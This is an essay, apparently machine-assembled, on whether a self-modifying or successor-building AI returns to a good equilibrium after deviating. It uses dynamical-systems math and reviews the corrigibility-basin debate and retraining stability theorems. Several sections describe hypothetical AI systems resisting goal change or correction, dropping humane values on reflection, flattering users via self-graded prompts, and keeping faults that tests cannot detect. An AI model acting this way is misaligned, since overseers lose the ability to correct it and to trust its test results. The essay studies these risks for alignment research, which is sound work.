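# How far from a good equilibrium a self-modifying AI can start and still return

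## Self-update loops, equilibria and basins of attraction

A self-update loop is a process in which an AI system's current version helps produce its next version, repeatedly. A flaw in one version can pass to the next, and over many rounds it may fade, persist or grow. The tools for telling these outcomes apart are older than AI. They come from the theory of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when one rule acts again and again on its own result. In the notation of that theory, the loop is

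x(t+1) = G(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the state after t rounds, and the update map G takes each state to the next. Suppose G leaves some state unchanged, and a system in that state behaves as people want. A system that starts exactly there stays there. Real systems start somewhere nearby, and the question is how close they must be to return to that state.

### Three loops

In the simplest case, a model changes only its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models the tools to do this. Each began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model read the current prompt, drafted replacements, tried them in test conversations and wrote an evaluation. It then either committed a new prompt, with a handover message to its successor, or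 declared that it had converged. Some models stopped within a few rounds, while one run was still going after a hundred.

In a retraining loop, the weights change. A model produces text or images, some of that output goes into the next training set with human-made data, and the next model is trained on the mixture. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers a broader family of loops, in which an agent's behaviour shapes the data and supervision that determine its future parameters. The feedback can be unintentional, since a developer who scrapes the web for training data will pick up text that earlier models wrote.

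A lab's models can also help build their successors. They write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, and the resulting model takes over the same work. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one still, and so on. Conitzer traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. At a workshop in October 2026, Conitzer's group first had to settle whether the term applies when people still carry out some of the steps. The answer makes little difference to the equation above. If researchers choose the experiments and managers approve the release, their decisions help turn one version into the next, so those decisions belong inside the loop.

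Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes such a lab from the inside. By May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, though people still chose which problems to work on. The essay says future models might solve alignment problems that people have not. It also warns of deviations that grow, because today's rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, "could compound as the models build their successors".

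By late 2026, labs were routinely using AI to speed up AI research, with people still involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace and that, tentatively, AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled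 researcher a few days, while people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. Progress is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that AI agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Conitzer tried using AI to build AI himself, as an ordinary user. An AI trained a small language model from scratch after a single prompt, and began improving that model after a second. The result was far weaker than the AI that trained it, which he attributes largely to the small scale of the training.

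### What the state has to contain

The state is whatever one must know about the current version to determine the next one. In Stroganov's experiment, it includes the handover message as well as the prompt, because both reach the next version. The model's provider also sets defaults that the experimenter cannot see. These are part of the map G as long as they stay fixed. If the provider changes them partway through a run, the later rounds follow a different map.

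Updates can also depend on chance. Stroganov's models picked their words partly at random, so the same prompt could lead to different successors. One can handle this by treating the state as a probability distribution over prompts, or by asking how likely a return is from each starting prompt. The definitions below are for the simpler case in which each state has exactly one successor.

A loop may also rewrite its own method of updating. *Dynamic Level Sets* (2026) points out that the rules of such a system generally vary with time, which would leave no single map G to study. The usual fix is to include the rules in the state. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does this for self-redesigning agents, treating parts of the agent's update function as components of the agent. G then amounts to a fixed instruction to run whatever update procedure the state currently contains.

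Nobody can write down the full state of a whole lab, which would include weights, code, data, computing hardware and the habits of several hundred people. We have to use a summary instead, and its current value must determine its next value. If two models with the same safety score can produce successors with different scores, then there is no map from one safety score to the next, however carefully we measure them.

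Another difficulty is that a lab wants its models to keep improving, so the full state never settles. An equilibrium can then exist only in a summary of the things that should stay the same, such as how a model responds to correction. Alternatively, one can track deviations from a moving path. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) does this for capability, treating researchers, laboratories, computing resources and evaluation procedures as one system. In its model, a small extra gain in capability grows from cycle to cycle if the ratio χa/σ is above one and fades if it is below one. Here a is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development pipeline, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

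Burtsev's model also shows how much a system's apparent stability depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose two labs learn from each other, and each passes on 0.6 of any deviation to its own next version and 0.6 to the other lab's. Either lab looks safe when studied alone, because 0.6 is less than one. But a deviation that both labs share grows by a factor of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 each round.

### Stable, attracting, globally attracting

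An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state e that the update map leaves unchanged, so G(e) = e. In the prompt loop, it would be a prompt that the model reads, tests and keeps. A loop may never settle at an equilibrium. The model might alternate for ever between two wordings, which is a limit cycle, or keep changing the prompt without repeating itself. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of loops in which each output becomes the next input, similarly classifies them as contractive, oscillatory or exploratory.

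An equilibrium is stable if small deviations stay small. Under the map x → x, for example, a loop that starts 0.01 away from zero stays 0.01 away forever. Zero is therefore a stable equilibrium, even though the loop never returns to it.

An equilibrium is attracting if it is stable and small deviations also vanish. Take the one-variable map

x → 0.5x + x³,

which will serve as the example map for comparing methods. Zero is an equilibrium. From 0.1 the loop goes to 0.051, then to about 0.026, and on towards zero. From 0.8 it goes to 0.91, 1.21 and 2.40, and never comes back. The reason is easy to see once one writes the right-hand side as x(0.5 + x²). Each round multiplies the state by 0.5 + x², and this factor is below one exactly when x² is below 0.5, that is, when x lies between about −0.707 and 0.707. The two endpoints are themselves equilibria, but unstable ones: the slightest push sends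 the loop either back to zero or off towards infinity.

An equilibrium is globally attracting if it is stable and the system returns to it from every starting point. Zero is globally attracting under the map x → 0.5x, because repeated halving brings any value towards zero. Close to zero, this map is almost indistinguishable from the example map. From x = 0.01, it goes to 0.005 and the example map goes to 0.005001, a difference of one part in 5,000. Someone who examined only small deviations would see halving in both maps and could not tell that the first recovers from any deviation while the example map does not return from starts beyond 0.707.

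The stability requirement in the last two definitions excludes equilibria that the system always returns to, but sometimes only after moving far away. For example, the possible states might form a circle, with the system always moving clockwise towards an equilibrium e. A system that starts just before e arrives almost at once, but one that starts just past e has to pass through every other state first. If people use each version of the AI as it appears, the eventual return does little to protect them from the versions along the way.

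### A bad equilibrium has a basin too

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to it. In the example map, the basin of zero is every number strictly between −0.707 and 0.707. A certified region is a set proved to lie inside the basin, and it may be much smaller. A proof that covers only the numbers from −0.3 to 0.3 would be correct but would miss more than half of the basin.

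An equilibrium can meet these definitions whether or not its behaviour is good. A good equilibrium is one where the system behaves as people want, and that judgment has to come from outside the mathematics. For example, the current prompt in a prompt loop might make the model flatter its users. The same model, with the same prompt, then grades the drafts for the next round, giving blunt drafts low marks and committing flattering ones. This makes the flattering prompt an equilibrium, quite possibly an attracting one, in which case the loop will undo small attempts to repair it.

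The wider that bad basin is, the harder the system is to repair. If a correction leaves the system inside the basin, later rounds of self-updating will return it to the bad equilibrium. To last, a correction must move the system out of the basin, and it helps only if the system lands in the basin of a better equilibrium.

Each start can converge to at most one equilibrium, so a bad basin can also grow by taking starting points from a good one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) gives an example from another field, using a model of how large a penalty the law will enforce. The model's state is a number m, with a stable equilibrium at m = 1, where penalties only compensate, and a more permissive stable equilibrium at a higher m. An unstable equilibrium between them separates the two basins. Raising a parameter called the uplift from 3 to 24 moves this boundary from 1.77 down to 1.53. A start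 at m = 1.6 therefore returns to 1 when the uplift is 3, but moves to the permissive equilibrium when the uplift is 24. The equilibrium at 1 stays in place and remains stable, so a test that uses only very small deviations would not detect that its basin has shrunk.

### How far, and in which direction

Measuring how far from an equilibrium a system can start requires a measure of distance, and AI systems have no obvious one. Two neural networks can have the same internal units in a different order, in which case they behave identically even though their weights are far apart. A small change in weights can also alter what a network does on some important input. Prompts have the same problem. In one step of Stroganov's longest run, GPT-4o swapped adjectives and section labels but kept the structure, so the vocabulary changed a lot while the substance barely did. A limit on starting distance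 proved in one measure may therefore mean very little in another.

Direction also matters, because a basin can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studied self-maintaining patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid world, by blocking out parts of a pattern's surroundings and recording whether the pattern recovered. The paper notes that these tests, like any single type of disturbance, reach only one slice of the basin.

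For the same reason, how far away the loop can start and still return is a different question from how likely it is to return from a random start. Suppose the state has 1,000 coordinates, and in each round 999 of them halve while the last one follows the example map. The loop returns to zero whenever the last coordinate starts between −0.707 and 0.707, whatever the others are. If starts are chosen at random at distance 5 from zero, that distance is spread over all the coordinates, so the last one is typically only about 0.16 from zero, and fewer than one start in 100,000 fails to return. But a start at distance 0.8 fails to return if all of that distance is along the last coordinate. Testing random starts would therefore make the loop look safe at seven times the distance at which it can fail.

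The source of the deviations determines which of the two questions matters. If deviations are random, the proportion that return is a reasonable thing to measure. But a flaw in a training signal pushes every version in the same direction, and there is no reason to expect that direction to be harmless.

Given a measure of distance and a good equilibrium e, let r be the distance from e to the nearest start that does not return to e, so that every start closer than r returns. This radius is √0.5, about 0.707, for the example map and infinite for a globally attracting equilibrium. It is at least s if a certified region contains every state closer than s to e, and at most s if a single start at distance s never returns.

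## The claim that a nearly aligned system will correct itself

Nobody has measured how far from a good equilibrium an AI system that helps build its successors can start and still return. Several researchers have argued that this distance should be large because a nearly aligned system, one whose goals almost match what people want, would help remove its remaining faults. If they are right, developers can get the goals roughly right and leave the other errors to later rounds of modification. Otherwise, a small early mistake could be permanent.

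### A system that wants its successor corrected

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017). A corrigible agent, broadly defined, helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing and leaves them in control. Christiano argues that most agents would design successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a slightly distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on, and copying errors may add to it. A corrigible agent would instead design successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may not know exactly what these are, but it knows that the overseer would like the distortion to shrink. Agents that start out slightly wrong in different ways would therefore end up in the same place, so developers only have to get "close enough".

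One can write this as a rough update map. Let d be the gap between the AI's preferences and the overseer's. Suppose that in each round the AI and its overseers notice a fraction p of the gap, correct a fraction q of what they notice, and introduce a new error ε. Then

d → (1 − pq)d + ε.

For an agent that copies its own preferences, pq is zero, and after 100 rounds the gap has grown by 100ε. If pq is 0.5, the gap settles at 2ε. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect the gap to settle as long as the agent stays corrigible. But p and q may fall as d grows, because the agent corrects the gap out of corrigibility, and a large enough gap may include a loss of corrigibility. Christiano accepts this, saying that the AI goes on managing the drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility.

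He compares the loop to a walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where one could fall off at any moment. He concedes that some "small" changes to a mind would send it off the beam, so designers have to keep the likely successors in the part of the space that looks like a ravine. He calls his argument "not at all formal".

The same essay describes a design with almost no basin of attraction. In this design, an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals and finds correction useful for reaching them. If their goals differ even slightly, the AI and its overseer become adversaries, and the AI stops accepting correction. The width of the basin therefore depends on why an AI accepts correction, and a test of whether it accepts correction may not reveal the reason.

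*0. CAST: Corrigibility As Singular Target* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI with most other goals will tend to resist having its goal changed, since it would then do less to achieve the old one. Harms argues that corrigibility is nearly unique among useful goals in not creating this resistance. An almost-corrigible AI should therefore help its creators make it more corrigible. In this version of the claim, people modify the AI, so p depends heavily on what people can notice. Harms makes the conclusion conditional on the effect being "strong enough", but gives no figure for how strong that is.

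Harms has since revised his view, partly after conversations with the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen. He still prefers corrigibility as a target, because a near miss at corrigibility seems easier to recover from than a near miss at human values. But he now thinks the image of a basin makes careful iteration look easier than it is. A small change to a network's weights can greatly change how corrigible it is, and a small gain in corrigibility may require a large change to the network. In the extreme case, every neural network might fall slightly short of full corrigibility, and closing that small gap would mean building an almost entirely new mind.

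He also withdrew his formal definition of corrigibility after finding that an agent maximising it would have reason to ruin the world. A self-modifying AI that converged perfectly on that definition would have reached a bad equilibrium.

### Could a system reason its way to better values?

Value learning is a design in which an AI treats human values as unknown and keeps improving its estimate of them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2024) argues that this design creates a basin of attraction, provided the AI starts close enough to alignment not to wreck the learning process. Dearnaley also argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not need to be designed this way. If its goals were close enough to alignment, it could work out that its creators would want it to do value learning, or find the idea in the alignment literature, and adopt it.

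Dearnaley states three requirements. First, the AI must be willing to change its own standard for choosing between outcomes for as long as that standard is significantly wrong. Any replacement looks worse by the current standard, so the AI has to judge the change in some other way. Second, the changes must aim at what humans want, which means the AI has to care about that already. Third, repeated updates must make net progress without taking the AI out of the basin. Dearnaley describes this as a large and challenging research project that the AI and its human partners must be able to carry out together.

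These conditions on G come close to restating the conclusion, because a loop that makes net progress and never leaves the basin converges by definition. The substantive claim is that a capable, nearly aligned AI would meet them. Dearnaley argues for this from the idea that a constructed thing gets its purpose from its makers. On this view, an AI that notices a mismatch between its goals and its makers' intentions has found a design flaw in itself and should want to fix it.

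One reader objected that this confuses the purpose people built a system for with the purpose the system pursues. A system could know that its goal defeats its builders' purpose and keep pursuing that goal. In the reader's view, getting an AI to put what people mean above what they say would amount to solving alignment, and Dearnaley had not explained how to do it. I find this objection hard to answer.

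Dearnaley describes part of the basin's edge. An AI trained on human writing may pick up human self-interest. An AI with a lot of it could follow his whole argument and still decline to change, while one with very little would agree to lose the rest. At some level in between, the two tendencies balance, and AIs that start on opposite sides of that level diverge. The points at ±0.707 in the example map are boundaries of the same kind. He thinks the level must be more than a small amount of self-interest, and concludes that the basin has "more than infinitesimal size". But that is true of every attracting equilibrium's basin in a space like that of the example map.

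In an earlier essay, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, Dearnaley argued that even quite crude approximations to alignment fall inside the basin if they meet a bare minimum, and that only a really bad screw-up would miss it. A commenter asked whether most human projects might be really bad screw-ups on the first try. Dearnaley answered that working through the ideas had convinced him alignment was much easier than he had assumed. Neither of them had figures for the width of the basin or the size of a typical first mistake, which would have to be compared to settle the question.

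### Whose idea of a flaw?

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to modify itself will fix what *it* regards as flaws. Suppose an AI ends up with something like human curiosity. On reflection, it might prefer to replace that curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. The AI would consider this a repair, even though by our standards it would be a step away from a future worth having. They think an AI could, "in an afternoon" of such reflection, lose whatever humane goals its engineers had managed to instil.

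Here p and q can both be close to one while the system moves away from the good equilibrium, because it is removing deviations from a different standard. The same thing happens when the flattering prompt gives its blunt replacements lower scores. Christiano would not dispute this, since he expects most agents to pass on their own preferences. The disagreement is over whether developers can build an agent that judges flaws by its overseer's standard.

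Christiano thinks an AI can fairly easily predict what people would object to. It does not need an accurate model of human preferences to predict that people want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they dislike being lied to, and such predictions improve as AI gets smarter. They help the AI notice a deviation, but to correct itself, the AI must also want the deviation gone. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that does not care about human welfare probably does not care about caring about it either. Christiano would respond by training the agent on its overseer's approval from the start, so that the predictions directly determine what it does. He grants that this leaves the agent vulnerable to mistakes wherever the learned predictor is unreliable.

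An AI that fully adopts its overseer's standard may still end up with the wrong values. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) points out that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, for example, or choose advisers who agree with them. The overseer and a corrigible AI then form a combined system with distorted values. That system can end well only if there is also a wide basin around the overseer's true values. Wei Dai adds that if this basin exists, approaches that aim at human values directly could rely on it too, and corrigibility loses much of its claimed advantage.

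Suppose the overseer is 0.3 away from their own true values and does not change, while the AI starts 0.5 away in the same direction and halves its distance to the overseer each round. The AI moves to 0.4, then 0.35, then 0.325, and settles at 0.3. Even though correction works perfectly, the AI ends up with the overseer's error. In this model, every state in which the AI agrees with the overseer is an equilibrium. The good equilibrium, where both are at distance zero, is stable but not attracting.

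One commenter rejected Wei Dai's argument outright. In a chain of corrigible AIs, every version refers back to the same, fairly stable people, so one version's mistake about them does not become the next version's starting point. A powerful AI could also work out what its overseers want more deeply, and it would be strange if every version got this wrong in the same way. This is a good answer to the worry that errors compound, but it removes the 0.3 only if the AI aims at what the overseers would want after reflection, and people reflect in different ways. Another commenter doubted that "true values" means anything except the values that careful reflection reliably reaches, in which case an AI could not miss the equilibrium for lack of a basin, because without a basin the equilibrium would not exist.

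The overseer may also change during the process. A reader of Christiano's essay worried that a chain of actions could end in a terrible state even if each action looked preferable in the situation the previous one created. The overseer would not see anything to correct at any step.

### Faults that testing can find, and faults it cannot

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen argues that some deviations are harder to spot than others, whereas p has so far been a single number for all of them. He imagines a team that must build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. The team will soon find and fix the leaks and the drag. But the customer needs a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and a lake cannot produce that kind of stress. To prepare for it, the team needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

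For an AI, the equivalent of the storm is its situation after it has helped with, say, ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen draws his examples of hidden faults from human psychology. A person may behave well out of habit and drop the habit on examining it, or may seek the approval of an imagined mentor and later know more than the mentor does. Faults like these may not appear in early tests, and the usual repair can make them harder to find. Developers add examples of the bad behaviour to the training data and train against it, which removes the behaviour, but they cannot tell whether it also removes the cause.

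Suppose a deviation has a part u that tests can detect and a part h that they cannot, and each round of testing and repair does this:

(u, h) → (0.5u, h).

Starting from u = 0.4 and h = 0.4, five rounds bring u down to 0.0125 and leave h at 0.4. The test results would show u converging to zero. But every state with u = 0 is an equilibrium of this loop, and developers cannot use the tests to tell the good one from the rest. If the system's circumstances then change so that h starts to affect what it does, the tests from the lake won't help developers correct it. Gillen describes this as the feedback loop running out of fuel.

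Perhaps the AI could report h itself. Gillen doubts that this would help much, because for most of the important changes the AI, like the researchers, is guessing what it will think later. A commenter asked about a middle stage in which the AI has begun to notice the problem and still wants to tell someone. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected many of the shifts to be sudden, since people usually notice all at once that they do not endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often keep habits long after they stop endorsing them, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen accepted the religious case as a decent analogy, with the AI's overseers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts early. Researchers could at least try to measure how much warning overseers would get.

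In the same discussion, Dearnaley also objected that a more capable AI can do more of the alignment work itself. If it treats corrections as evidence about what people want, then a surprising correction should lead it to look for explanations it had missed. In the terms used here, capability would move faults from h to u. Gillen replied that some nearly aligned systems will correct themselves, but that the faults they correct were never the important ones. The dangerous faults are those a system would keep after reflecting on them, and more intelligence gives it no reason to report those. Seth Herd, who had been more optimistic about this approach, wrote that he now agreed there "really isn't much of a basin".

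Gillen concludes that the iterative path is almost guaranteed to fail. He considered several accounts of how an intelligent system might work and, for each, looked for faults that could pass every test and cause trouble later. He admits that a determined search for flaws can turn up implausible ones and lead him to overestimate the risk. His argument is a strong reason to expect that h is not zero, but it doesn't measure how large h is or how large it can get before the system stops cooperating.

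### When new errors arrive faster than corrections

Abram Demski gave the most careful optimistic answer to Wei Dai, guessing in the comments that the basin is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". He thinks whether it is wide enough depends on building the system with suitable care. The system should look for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. If it starts close enough, it could then remove mistakes faster than it adds them. Simply building each version from the current best guess would instead produce a random walk. Demski also thinks general principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular values, and that the system can check them by seeing which prove useful.

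If Demski is right about the shape, the thinnest dimension sets the radius r. His condition about rates also affects the width itself. Add a constant new error ε to each round of the example map:

x → 0.5x + x³ + ε.

With ε = 0.1, a loop that starts at zero settles at about 0.22, and the upper edge of the basin moves in from 0.707 to about 0.57. Once ε exceeds about 0.136, the loop has no settling point near zero, so even a system that starts out perfect drifts upwards and does not come back. A steady supply of small errors in one direction can therefore eliminate a basin that looks wide when there are no new errors.

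In reply, Wei Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough. He gave what he called a generous estimate that three people were then working full-time on how an AI should reason about philosophy, or about people's preferences over their own preferences, in relation to AI risk.

### How close is "close enough"?

Christiano needs an agent that is "close enough", Harms an effect that is "strong enough" and Demski a builder who is "appropriately careful". Nobody has put a number on any of these, and more reasoning of the same kind is unlikely to supply one. The optimistic arguments give grounds for thinking that small deviations shrink. Take the family of maps

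x → 0.5x + kx³,

where k can be any positive number. Small deviations roughly halve under every one of them. But the loop returns to zero only from starts closer than √(0.5/k), which is 0.707 when k is 1, about 0.071 when k is 100, and about 0.007 when k is 10,000. An argument that a nearly corrigible agent wants its remaining faults corrected applies equally well to all three.

The pessimistic arguments do not determine k either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe systems that start outside the basin, and such systems exist for every value of k. They and Christiano disagree about whether training would put a system inside. Answering this would require at least an upper limit on k, a way to measure x that includes the faults tests miss, and an estimate of how far x usually is from zero after training.

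## What the Jacobian at an equilibrium proves

Most stability results for self-update loops come from examining the update map G only at the equilibrium. If G is smooth, a small deviation d from an equilibrium e becomes approximately Jd one round later, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of G at e. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the output changes with coordinate j of the input. In one dimension, J is the derivative, which is 0.5 at zero for the example map x → 0.5x + x³.

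J acts on the deviation every round, so whether the deviation eventually dies out depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which J scales the directions it does not turn. The spectral radius, ρ(J), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues.

### The linearization theorem

If G has continuous derivatives around e and ρ(J) is below one, then by the linearization theorem there is a distance δ > 0 such that the loop returns to e from every start closer to e than δ.

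The proof first chooses a measure of distance, possibly a stretched or tilted version of the ordinary one, in which multiplying by J shrinks every deviation to at most ρ(J) + η times its size. Such a measure exists for any η > 0, so η can be chosen small enough that ρ(J) + 2η is still below one. Because the map's derivatives are continuous, its Jacobian differs from J by at most η throughout some ball around e. Inside that ball, each round multiplies the distance to e by at most ρ(J) + 2η. A loop that starts in the ball therefore never leaves it, and its distance from e falls at least geometrically.

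δ comes from the radius of that ball. Continuity guarantees that the ball exists but gives no radius. To get one, we would need a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes as the state moves away from e, which is what contraction bounds use.

No proof can derive δ from J alone. The maps x → 0.5x + kx³ from the previous section all have derivative 0.5 at zero, yet their basins narrow as k grows. These maps differ only in their unit of measurement, since substituting y = √k · x turns each of them into y → 0.5y + y³. Changing units changes every distance but not the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, so no formula that uses only the eigenvalues can produce a distance.

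The spectral radius measures how fast a small deviation eventually fades, and an equilibrium with a smaller spectral radius can have a narrower basin. The map x → 0.1x + 100x³ removes 90% of a very small deviation in one round, but it returns to zero only from starts within 0.095 of it. The map x → 0.9x + x³ removes only 10% of a very small deviation, but it returns from any start within 0.316 of zero.

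### When the spectral radius is one or more

If ρ(J) is above one, the equilibrium is unstable, which means that the loop can start as close to e as we like and still move out to some fixed distance. Other starts may still return. Under (u, v) → (0.5u, 2v), for example, the loop returns to zero only if v starts at exactly zero. *On nonlinear stabilization of linearly unstable maps*, a 2016 paper, proves that when J is normal (it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another), some deviations grow at the rate ρ(J), provided the error of the linear approximation vanishes fast enough near e. At the edges of the example map's basin, for instance, the derivative is 2, so a small distance from the edge roughly doubles each round.

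An unstable equilibrium is not necessarily disastrous. For example, a loop that follows x → 1.1x − x³ and starts slightly above zero moves away and settles at about 0.316. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the system behaves at 0.316, which the Jacobian at zero does not describe.

When ρ(J) is exactly one, the Jacobian does not determine whether nearby starts return to the equilibrium. The maps x → x − x³, x → x + x³ and x → x all have derivative 1 at zero. Under the first, nearby starts return to zero, but slowly: the loop needs about 150 rounds to get from 0.1 to 0.05. Under the second, every start except zero moves away, and under the third, every start stays where it is.

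Two loops from the previous section are of this kind. In one, testing halves the visible faults and leaves the hidden ones unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1. In the other, an AI adopts the values of an overseer who does not change, and the eigenvalues are the same. Both loops are stable without being attracting. A drift too small to notice in a single round would determine where such a loop ends up.

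### Deviations that grow before they shrink

A spectral radius below one guarantees that small deviations shrink eventually, but they may grow first. Consider the loop

u → 0.5u + 10v, v → 0.5v.

The Jacobian is the matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], and both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the deviations start at u = 0 and v = 0.01, u is 0.1 after one round, ten times the original deviation. It is still 0.1 after the second round, and the total deviation does not fall below 0.01 until the eighth. Here v could represent a slight bias in how a model grades drafts of its own prompt, and u the flattery in the prompt it commits. Users would still be exposed to the flattery while the bias halves each round.

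A matrix's norm, or largest singular value, is the most it can stretch any deviation in one step, and here it is about 10.02. For a normal matrix the norm equals the spectral radius, so only a non-normal matrix can produce this kind of growth. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through the two-dimensional case and separates three things: the eigenvalues, which set the long-run decay; growth in a single step; and growth that peaks some rounds later and depends on the starting direction.

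Temporary growth also narrows the basin. Suppose u follows the example map as well:

u → 0.5u + u³ + 10v, v → 0.5v.

Without the 10v term, the loop returns whenever u starts within 0.707 of zero, whatever v is. With it, a start at u = 0 and v = 0.05 sends u to 0.5, 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and then upward without limit, because u has passed 0.707 by the time v fades. The term reduces the radius r, the distance to the nearest start that does not return, from 0.707 to about 0.05 or less without changing the eigenvalues at zero. *Non-normality, optimality and synchronization* (2022) makes the same point for continuous-time systems. It compares the same start under normal and non-normal Jacobians, and with a non-normal one the system still returns only if the temporary growth is not too large.

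Deviations can keep growing even when the spectral radius is below one at every version along the way, so computing it at each version is not a reliable check either. Suppose that in odd rounds v feeds into u with a factor of 10, as above, and in even rounds u feeds into v with the same factor. Every round has spectral radius 0.5, yet each pair of rounds multiplies some deviations by about 100. This cannot happen at an equilibrium, because the same J applies every round, but away from it the Jacobian changes from state to state. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) constructs maps whose Jacobians have a spectral radius below one at every state but whose deviations keep growing in the long run.

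### Retraining on one's own output

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) gave the first theorem of this type for models that train on their own output. The state is the model's parameter vector θ. In each round, the model generates λ synthetic examples for every real one, then trains further on both. The real examples stay the same from round to round. The equilibrium is θ*, the parameters that give the real data the highest likelihood. It is good only in the sense that the model imitates the data as well as its design allows, whatever the data contain.

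θ* is an equilibrium for every λ. By definition, no other parameters fit the real data better, and no other model fits the samples from a distribution better than that distribution itself. So neither half of the training mixture gives the model a reason to move.

If the model starts slightly away from θ*, the real data pull it towards θ* and the synthetic data pull it towards where it already is. When the model class can match the real distribution perfectly, the result for small deviations is a weighted average of these two points, and J is λ/(1 + λ) times the identity matrix. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, half of the deviation remains after each round. With no real data and unlimited samples, the model reproduces itself exactly, so all of the deviation remains and the spectral radius is one.

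The outcome in that last case depends on sampling error. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Gaussian distribution, refitted each round to a finite sample from its predecessor, loses its spread however large the sample is. Their formula implies that its expected standard deviation halves about every 25 rounds with 10 samples per round, and about every 275 rounds with 100.

Real models do not match their data perfectly, so the theorem needs three quantities:

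- ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's output and the real data, roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- α measures how sharply the real-data likelihood peaks at θ*. The theorem assumes that the likelihood curves downwards in every direction, by at least α. This fails for a network in which one can rescale some weights against others without changing the output.
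- L limits how much the curvature of the log-likelihood can differ between nearby data points, for parameters close to θ*.

If λ(1 + Lε/α) is below 1/2, then

‖J‖ ≤ λ(α + εL) / (α − λ(α + εL)) < 1.

Suppose Lε/α is 0.2. With λ = 0.3, the bound is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, so a very small deviation shrinks by at least 44% each round. With λ = 0.4, the bound is 0.92, and with λ = 0.42, the condition fails. Because the theorem bounds the norm of J as well as its spectral radius, it also rules out temporary growth of small enough deviations, at least when measured by ordinary distance between parameters.

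The condition is stricter than necessary. Even for a perfect model, it requires λ to be below 0.5, although the exact factor, λ/(1 + λ), is below one for every finite λ. This is because the proof writes J as an infinite series with alternating signs, then adds the sizes of the terms as though none cancelled. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, avoid this step and get the condition λ < α/(2Lε), provided α is larger than Lε. If Lε/α is 0.2, λ can be anything below 2.5, which means fewer than five synthetic examples for every two real ones.

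Neither version gives a value for δ. Bertrand and colleagues conclude only that some δ > 0 exists. They "speculate" that ε could control the size of δ, given further assumptions about the smoothness of the training objective. Their assumptions about curvature also hold only "close enough" to θ*, and they don't specify how close that is.

The missing value also matters for the second theorem, which covers finite samples. It assumes that, with high probability, each round's update lands within a certain error of the ideal one. Part of this error comes from imperfect optimisation, and the rest shrinks like 1/√n as the number of samples n grows. If each round leaves at most 0.56 of the old deviation, the model's eventual distance from the equilibrium is at most about 2.3 times the error of a single round. The bound rises slowly with the number of rounds, since every round is another chance of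 an unlucky sample.

The proof applies the same shrinking factor in every round, which is valid only while the model stays within δ of θ*. With a factor of 0.56, the model stays within that distance if no single error exceeds 0.44δ. The theorem does not list this condition, and without a value for δ nobody can calculate how many samples would satisfy it.

### The image experiments

Bertrand and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, and FFHQ-64, a set of 70,000 faces at 64 by 64 pixels. They further trained diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn noise into images, on mixtures with different values of λ. After each round they scored the output by FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike.

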